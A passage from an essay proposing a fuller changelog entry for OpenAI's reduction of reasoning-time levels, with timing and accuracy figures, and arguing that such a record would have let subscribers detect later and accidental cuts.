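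The change reduced median thinking time on our test questions from 9 to 6 seconds at the Light setting and from 30 to 20 seconds at Standard. Times at Extended and Heavy stayed at 75 and 200 seconds. At Standard, the share of correct answers on 5,000 hard questions fell from 71% to 69%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points on the drop. We did not test long conversations or uploaded files.

Reason:       In our experiments, users preferred faster answers.
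To go back:   The old Standard level is no longer available.
              Choose Extended for more thinking. It takes longer than
              the old Standard did.
```

OpenAI could have written this entry without revealing a secret, a user's data or a way around a safeguard. It had already used the experiments to make its decision, so the entry wouldn't have spoiled them. A marketing department would want to remove the line about accuracy, but subscribers with difficult questions need that line more than any other.

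Subscribers who followed the instructions for going back could not restore the old Standard exactly, because the menu had no equivalent. They had to accept either less thinking or a longer wait. OpenAI could have kept the old level available for a month while people adjusted.

When OpenAI lowered Standard again on February 3, it would have added a second record linked to the first. Someone comparing saved answers from December and February could then have added up the two cuts, which isn't possible with OpenAI's actual note because it doesn't include their sizes.

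The record might also have exposed the accidental cut to Extended on the same day. To fill in the line for Extended, someone would have had to measure it on the version about to go live, and would probably have found less than 75 seconds. If the mistake had been introduced after the measurement, a subscriber could have timed Extended and shown that the published figure was wrong.
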